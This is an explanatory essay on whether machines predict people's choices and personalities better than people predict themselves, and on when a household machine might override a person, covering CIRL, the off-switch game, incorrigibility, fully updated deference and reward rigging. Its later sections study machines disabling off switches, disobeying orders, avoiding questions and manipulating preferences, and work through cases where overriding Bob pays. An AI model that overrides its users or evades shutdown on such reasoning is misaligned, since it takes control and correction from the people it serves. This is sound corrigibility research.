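Researchers often use personality to test whether machines can model people, because it summarises a lot of behaviour in a few numbers. In 2010, Simine Vazire compared people's ratings of themselves with ratings by friends and strangers, and checked all the ratings against how people behaved in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and self-esteem, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, where people have a motive to flatter themselves. For traits such as talkativeness, it made little difference who did the rating.

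The claim that computers know us better than our friends do comes mostly from research on Facebook. *Toward Psychoinformatics* describes an early study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, who used the pages that more than 58,000 people had "liked" to predict their scores on five broad personality traits. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.43, and a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people.

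In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and David Stillwell compared computers' ratings of people with friends' ratings. According to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, they used a statistical method that picks out the most informative likes, and tested it on people whose data it hadn't been fitted to. The computer's ratings correlated with people's ratings of themselves at 0.56, and a friend's at 0.49.

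This was an impressive result for such simple data, but the computer was scored against people's own ratings, so it could at best have matched them. The same is true of a more recent study of over 160 people, described in the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*. AI models rated personality from recordings of people talking about their lives and thoughts, and often agreed with people's self-ratings more closely than friends and family did. If someone wrongly thinks of herself as easy-going, a model scores higher by agreeing with her than by rating her accurately.

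Youyou and colleagues found that the computer's personality ratings were more closely related to some outcomes, such as drug use, than people's own ratings were. But these people had rated their personalities, and nobody asked them to forecast their drug use. Someone who takes drugs every weekend can predict their future use from that habit, without a personality score.

### Predicting the next choice

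Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a more general predictor, called Centaur, from Llama, an open language model from Meta. They trained Llama further on over ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Given a description of the experiment and what a participant had done so far, Centaur had to predict that person's next response.

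Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the responses people actually made (a geometric mean, calculated from the published scores). The specialised models that psychologists had built for each task assigned about 57%, and Llama without the extra training assigned 56%. Centaur predicted responses better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where such models were available. It also did well on tasks it hadn't seen in training, including a gambling game with three options, although the closest games in its training data had only two.

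So Centaur predicts individual choices better than psychologists' existing theories do. This doesn't show that it predicts people better than they predict themselves, which would be hard to test in these experiments. Someone asked which button she will press in two seconds can decide on one and then press it. A fair test would need a gap long enough for her to change her mind or forget, as Bob does between Sunday and Monday.

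Critics have questioned whether we can learn much from Centaur about how people think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually recall about seven. Others suspect that it continues patterns in a participant's earlier choices without making much use of the task description. Such a shortcut is good enough for predicting choices, but it could mislead us about why people make them.

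### Simulating particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to imitate specific people. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants then filled in surveys, played games for real money, and repeated everything two weeks later. In the revised version of the study, the researchers removed the questions they wanted to test and others that overlapped with them, then gave the remaining material to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to answer as each person would.

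The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. This table shows how often each method picked the answer the person had given.

| Source of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| AI given only demographic details | 60.4% |
| AI given the interview | 69.4% |
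| AI given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller AI also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and politics were hardly better than guessing the most popular answer, while predictions based on an interview were much better. But the model was partly repeating what people had told it. In the interviews, people directly stated their answers to about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring their answers to about another four in ten. A model like this reproduces a person's view of herself, including any mistakes in it.

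The model did much worse at predicting choices with money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.29 on average when it had both the interview and the surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated people also made choices closer to those that would earn the most money than real people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when incentives change.

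Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to over 500 questions, then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job.

The accuracy score starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the error, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. A model that knew only a person's demographic details scored 0.746, one that knew nothing about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to this score.

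The information beyond demographics helped more with predicting which people would give higher answers than others. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for twins based on demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4% of the variation between people.

Some studies report much higher correlations because they compare answers across questions instead of across people. Suppose almost everyone likes holidays and dislikes queues. If a model predicts the same typical answers for everybody, its predictions will correlate well with both Nora's answers and Maya's, even though they contain nothing that distinguishes the two people.

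The two projects' results are compatible because their methods differed. Park and colleagues used standard survey questions on subjects close to those people had already discussed, while Peng and colleagues used new studies on a wide range of subjects. The newer model may also have helped. Peng and colleagues found that simulations resembled a generic person more than the individual. Park and colleagues found the same when they supplied only demographic details, but with the interview and surveys, the simulation agreed with the real person on 73% of answers and with a generic simulation on 64%.

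Predicting a group average is a different task, in which errors about individuals can cancel. The economist Steve Bickley describes a study in *Nature*, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which language models predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulations ranked the effects by size well, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made them about five times too large. Peng and colleagues found that their twins missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers say is roughly as inaccurate as asking ten people.

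A model's accuracy also depends on what it is predicting. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) compared a language model with statistical models trained on growing amounts of data from a long-running survey of American households. The language model already contained a lot of useful information about some economic variables and much less about others.

### Why repeating an answer is not a forecast

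An earlier version of Park and colleagues' study became known for simulations that were "85% accurate". *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was a ratio, meaning that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people gave the same answers two weeks later. On the newer figures, the best simulation without special training reaches 92% by the same measure (72.8 divided by 79.5).

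The participants were answering the questions again, not trying to predict their answers, and may have changed their minds, misread a question or wavered between two answers. A score of 100% therefore wouldn't show that the machine can predict people as well as they can predict themselves.

Suppose Nora is slightly unsure about a yes-or-no question and says yes with probability $p$ each time, independently. The chance that her two answers match is

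$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

while someone who always predicts her more likely answer is right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. If $p$ is 0.9, she matches herself 82% of the time, but a machine that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. It appears to know her better than she knows herself. Yet if we had asked Nora which answer she was more likely to give, she could have said yes and been right 90% of the time too.

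The comparison can also make people seem better at predicting themselves than they are. If Bob says in a survey that he won't smoke next week and gives the same answer two weeks later, his answers match even if he smoked every day in between.

A fairer test would be to count the cigarettes Bob smokes on Monday and compare the total with the forecasts he and the machine made on Sunday. Researchers should also let Bob see his own record before he makes his forecast. If that made his forecasts as accurate as the machine's, the machine's advantage would have come from keeping better records rather than from understanding him.

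The machine would also have to keep its forecast secret. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's paradox, in which a player's reward depends on a prediction of what they will choose. After each round they learned what an AI had predicted. The AI never changed how it made its predictions, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed how they played. Someone who saw only the results might have thought the AI was learning to predict the players better.

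### Where machines are ahead

Computers matched people's ratings of their own personalities more closely than their friends did, and Centaur predicted choices in experiments better than specialised theories did. Simulations based on long interviews can predict many survey answers much better than demographic details can. None of these tests compared the machine's predictions with people's own forecasts of the same behaviour.

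A machine would probably predict people better than they predict themselves where they are reliably overoptimistic and it has access to their record. The daffodil study suggests that even a simple correction for optimism could help. A machine is less likely to do better where the outcome depends on a plan or a change of heart that only the person knows about. There is even less evidence on whether a machine could explain people's behaviour better than they can. Experiments have shown that people are often wrong about what influenced them, but Morris and colleagues' study compared them directly only with other people, who did worse.

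None of these results shows that a machine knows people's values better than they do. To show that, a study would need a way to check what those values were, and these studies checked predictions only against what people said or chose. In Morris and colleagues' study, what people said mostly matched what they chose. The two differ for Bob, who says he wants to stop smoking but smokes the next day. A machine that predicted both correctly would get full marks on both tests, but that wouldn't show that it knew his values.

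## What a machine should do when its estimate contradicts the person

Suppose a household machine estimates a 95% chance that Bob would be better off if it threw away his cigarettes, and Bob tells it to leave them alone. It could throw them away anyway, do as he says, or talk to him first. The best choice depends partly on how often Bob and the machine are each right, and partly on what it means to be right about Bob's values.

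### A game in which only the person knows the goal

In ordinary IRL, the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out that this misses what a person could teach the robot if she were willing. For example, someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches won't show it where she keeps the spare beans. They proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions, and the human's preferences $\theta$. The human knows $\theta$ but the robot doesn't. The robot shouldn't want coffee for itself, only for her to get what she wants. This shared goal gives her a reason to teach the robot her preferences and gives the robot a reason to learn them.

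In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was working alone would learn only that she prefers staples, so it would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that takes her choice as a sign that she values the two about equally will make 50 of each, worth 50.

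The game assumes that $\theta$ never changes and that she knows its value. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that she act rationally, but still assumed she knows the reward fully. That assumption seems fair for paperclips. But someone with no settled price for a mug has no $\theta$ to teach, and Bob would teach the robot different things in the morning and the evening.

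### The off switch

The same researchers then asked, in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), when a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot can take an action at once, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A robot that is sure of its goal often has a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. But if it is unsure what the human wants, it can learn from her decision. If she is rational, she will stop the action exactly when it would harm her, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

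People make mistakes, however. Say that throwing away the cigarettes is worth +10 to Bob with probability $p$, which is above one half, and −10 otherwise. Switching the machine off is worth 0. Bob judges the action correctly except with probability $e$. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is $10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$. If it waits, he allows a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so the expected value is

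$$10\,p\,(1-e) - 10\,(1-p)\,e = 10(p-e)$$

Waiting is better only while $e$ is below $1-p$. This table shows what happens as the machine becomes more confident, if Bob is wrong 10% of the time.

| Machine's confidence $p$ | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for Bob | Highest error rate at which waiting is still as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
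| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

Bob is equally reliable in every row. The machine's reason to wait for him disappears only because it has become more confident in its own estimate.

Sometimes a machine should not let the person overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show him a big red off switch. The car has the correct goal, and the toddler can't tell whether the car is pursuing it.

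They also work out a more general case, in which the robot's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\dot\pi^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

where $\dot\pi^H$ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when it is slightly better for her, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait only if her decisions respond to how good the action is. If they don't respond at all, the first term is zero, and the robot has no more reason to respect the switch than it has to stand outside waiting for lightning to strike.

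Later work removed some of the simplifying assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models the human's decision as a message from someone with limited rationality, and confirms that a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

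Designers can't solve the problem just by making machines doubt themselves more. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made the robot easier to correct but less helpful, and its helpfulness fell further when it had more options.

### When the confidence is misplaced

The figures in the table are right only if the machine's confidence is accurate. Suppose the machine is 95% confident, but actions it is that confident about turn out well only 60% of the time. It calculates that overruling Bob gains 0.5. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5, so overruling him leaves him 3 worse off.

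The machine also needs an estimate of Bob's error rate, which it can overestimate if it counts every rejection as his mistake. If 60% of its proposals are good and Bob misjudges 10% of both the good and the bad ones, he will wrongly reject 6% of all proposals and rightly reject 36%. The machine would then conclude that he is wrong 42% of the time, and that estimate would rise if its proposals got worse.

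*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the human wants. The paper proves that if the robot's model is correct, obeying every order is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains from disobeying, although it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

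The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose three trains cost £20, £30 and £40 and take two, three and four hours, and Nora asks for the middle one because it has a quiet carriage. If the robot considers only price and time, no way of weighing them makes the middle train better than both others, so it will treat her order as a mistake and book a different train. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots that tracked irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than the one that always obeyed.

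Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey at first and check how many of the orders are consistent with its model. If too many are inconsistent, it should keep obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. They advise aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience until the models are better.

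*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a machine that modifies itself in pursuit of a narrow measure of performance might discard whatever it uses to represent ideas such as consent or harm. If people then corrected it about consent, it would treat their corrections as noise.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly a machine can harm a person by overriding her when its program contains an error. In Carey's game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value the risky action has for her. In 10% of games, a programmer's sign error makes the robot count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54, so it takes the risky action whatever she says. This harms her in 5% of games, and the losses average 2.5 across all games, which is more than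 the 2 she can win at most in any one game.

Giving her an off switch doesn't help by itself, because the faulty robot has no reason to respond to it. If engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. She then gets a score of 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest. But this works only if the robot can't avoid situations where she could press the switch. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown is no better. If the reward is large, a working robot will shut itself down too, and if it exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have received, a trivial benefit is enough to make it avoid the switch.

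Carey adds that a wrong prior could cause the same trouble as a wrong sign. The theorems that favour waiting assume that the robot draws the right beliefs from the evidence, but people want an off switch for the cases where it doesn't. Checking the robot's predictions can miss such errors. If its model of the world treats a good action and a bad one as the same, the robot could predict her orders perfectly and still carry out the bad action every time. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

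### Whether the machine should ever finish learning

Even a machine with a good model of people might stop deferring to them once it has learned enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It is an objection to a plan in which designers make a machine unsure of its goal and have it believe that people know more about that goal, so that it lets them shut it down. The machine would do better to learn the goal by observing people, and then it would have no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. The off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game, and a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

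In the example with Bob, a machine that starts out 60% confident that throwing away his cigarettes is good for him would become 95% confident after just one piece of evidence that is 13 times as likely if this is true as if it is false. It would then overrule Bob if he is wrong more than 5% of the time.

This is harmless if the machine has learned the right thing, but dangerous if it has finished learning and is still wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an explanation of the dispute between Yudkowsky's organisation and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure what that colour is. It might gladly ask people about colours, but it is already certain that it should make paperclips.

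Russell replies that a machine should never become certain of what people want. As long as it remains uncertain, a person who reaches for the off switch may have information that it lacks.

Partial identifiability seems to support Russell, since it guarantees that some doubt will remain however long a machine watches. A recent result shows that this can happen even with a perfectly rational person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers two possible goals, where every action that is best for the true goal is also best for the other. Suppose boiling water is the only sensible first step if Nora wants tea, while if she wants pasta she could equally well start by chopping tomatoes. A machine that starts at even odds and sees her boil water will be only two-thirds confident that she wants tea. If $k$ actions are best for the true goal, $m$ are best for the other, and $b$ is the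 machine's initial confidence in the true one, its confidence after seeing her act is

$$\frac{b/k}{b/k + (1-b)/m}$$

which is below 1 however rational she is.

But lasting doubt can be small. A machine that started out 91% confident that Maya was indifferent would stay that confident however long it watched her at the open gym. If it estimated that she was wrong about such things more than 9% of the time, it would ignore her when she said she was sporty. A rule against certainty permits this, since the machine isn't certain. Maya's answer can still give the machine information that watching her never could, so it has a lasting reason to ask as long as it considers her reliable enough.

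Bob's case is a bigger problem for Russell's reply. Suppose the machine is only 60% confident that Bob would be better off without cigarettes, and nothing he does could ever change that. It expects him to object to losing them whether he enjoys smoking or is addicted, so his objection gives it no information. If it waits, he says no and the result is worth 0, while acting at once is worth 2 in expectation. So the machine throws the cigarettes away, even though it is very unsure that this is right.

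The same is true for any response that doesn't depend on what is good for him. If he allows the action with probability $q$ whether or not it is good for him, waiting is worth $10q(2p-1)$, which is never more than acting at once. This is because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, an agent that can't learn any more about its reward function behaves exactly as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one.

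Bob's protection therefore depends on the machine assuming that his objections are evidence about his values, an assumption his behaviour alone can't establish. Without it, the machine has no reason to listen to him, even if it doubts its estimate.

### When the machine changes what it measures

So far, the machine's actions have not changed Bob's preferences. A machine he lives with might change them, and its estimate could then become accurate because his preferences had shifted to match it.

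Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to try to define when a machine has overridden someone's preferences instead of serving them. They suggest that a machine overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour scores badly on that function, as a manipulative advertisement might.

The definition has an odd consequence for people who already make mistakes. Suppose Bob really does want to stop smoking. If the machine leaves him alone, he keeps smoking and his regret is high, so the definition counts leaving him alone as overriding him. If it altered his brain so that he pursued his own goals perfectly, his regret would be zero. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of the argument for disobedient robots, because a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from anyone irrational. They acknowledge that the mathematics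 doesn't yet include mental integrity or self-determination, which are presumably why most people would object to the operation.

A machine could also tamper with its own learning process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother even if doing so carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, because 9 is still better than 1.

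In another version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The researchers trained a simple agent in this situation, and it learned never to ask. Its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely to be right unless it asked, so it pursued the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. By the standard it would have learned from either parent, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9. A household machine designed this way might likewise avoid asking Bob about smoking, because his answer would give it a harder job.

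Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to learn. An agent can still manipulate a process that isn't riggable. They describe a chess-playing agent that gets white or black on the toss of a coin and can swap which side it is rewarded for. Swapping leaves the chance of each reward even, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. They prefer a stronger condition, that facts outside the agent's control fix the reward function. One way to meet it is to tell the agent to maximise the reward that people would have written down if nobody had turned it on. The agent could still forge a note, but the forgery would not be evidence of what they would have written.

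For Bob, this means serving the values he would have had without the machine. That rules out manipulation, but it also rules out learning from views he forms through a good conversation with it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can adjust while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Bob's ability to correct the machine also gives it an incentive to influence him.

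Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person should count when the machine can change him. In their main example, a recommendation system can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he values being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. One exposure turns him into a believer, who values being shown another at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original state.

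| Whose evaluation counts | Conspiracy theories at every step | None |
|---|---|---|
| The man as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| The man as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |
| The man as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |

If a man would hate the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist but would be more satisfied once he was one, a system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will make him one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning optimise roughly this objective, and that standard RLHF is closer to using the person's evaluation at the end.

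Using his original evaluation gives the right answer here, but it would also keep feeding conspiracy theories to a man who already believed them at the start. Making the system short-sighted would help in this case, because the benefit of influencing him begins only at the third step. But it would make clickbait more attractive, since the harm comes later, when people stop trusting the recommendations. The researchers compare eight objectives and find that each either allows some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their most careful proposal lets the system act only if every version of the man would rate the result at least as highly as being left alone, which in this example means doing nothing.

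They then give a different example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and lying on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. If it nudges her anyway, she becomes energetic and is glad it did. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can distinguish the two cases.

If the machine threw away Bob's cigarettes and he thanked it a year later, its estimate of his preferences may have been right all along. But he might also have thanked it if it had kept handing him cigarettes until he became a contented smoker. His later approval can't show that the first estimate was right unless we also know how the machine changed him.

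### Overriding, deferring and asking

Overriding someone is easiest to defend when she has made a factual mistake and nobody doubts her goal. Hardly anyone would object if a machine took away a glass of bleach that she had mistaken for water. To defend overriding Bob in the same way, we have to think that there is a fact about what is good for him and that he can get it wrong. Railton thinks this about Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk, and researchers who model human biases usually assume something similar. On this view, Bob's objection is one piece of evidence, and a machine with enough evidence against it should act.

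That argument is valid, but the machine's confidence has to be justified, and predicting Bob well isn't enough to justify it. A machine that overrides him also loses the objections that might have revealed its mistake.

The same formula gives a different answer if Bob's own considered judgement defines his values. On that view, he can't be wrong about what he values once he has thought about it properly, so $e$ is zero for that question. Waiting is then worth $10p$, which is more than $10(2p-1)$ unless the machine is certain. Better prediction doesn't change this, though the machine may still be more accurate than Bob about matters of fact.

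Suppose a smoker decides in the morning not to smoke, then asks a machine for his cigarettes in the evening. If the morning decision is his considered judgement, the machine might be deferring to him when it refuses.

Those who think behaviour can't separate values from mistakes have another reason to defer. On their view, $p$ and $e$ can't be estimated from data alone, because both depend on a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake. If somebody has to supply that assumption, it might as well be Bob. The proof that every reward function fits every policy supports deferring to him no more than it supports overriding him. The case for deferring needs the further premise that people are entitled to settle such questions about their own lives, which most of us probably accept for adults but not for toddlers.

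The machine could also give Bob its reasons and then let him decide. Suppose it is 90% confident and Bob is wrong 20% of the time. Acting at once is worth 8, and waiting for his decision is worth 7. If a short explanation would cut his error rate to 5%, explaining and then waiting is worth 8.5, which makes it the best choice as long as the burden of the conversation on him is less than 0.5. This can work even if Bob judges poorly at first, provided he judges well once he hears the facts. Benavoli and colleagues analyse how the burden of communicating affects what people and machines should say to each other, and extend the problem to options that a person can't compare.

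*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a paper on machines that refuse orders, holds that the user who gave the order must be able to override the machine's objection and make it comply. In Bob's house, the machine could say once that it thinks he would be happier without the cigarettes, explain why, and leave them where they are if he still wants them.

Researchers who think the ambiguity comes from a lack of the right data will see such a conversation as one more measurement, and often an easy one to make. Others doubt that Bob has a single true reward function and see the conversation as partly how he makes up his mind. They would judge the machine by whether it treated him fairly, for example by telling him what he would miss about smoking as well as what he would gain by stopping.

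The calculation also leaves out the risk that an explanation will bring Bob round to the machine's view without improving his judgement. In the extreme case, the machine can talk him into anything, so he agrees whether its plan is good or bad. Waiting for his permission is then worth $10(2p-1)$, the same as acting without it. His consent protects him only if he would have refused a bad plan. Designers could test this in trials by having the machine argue for plans they know are bad and counting how often people refuse.
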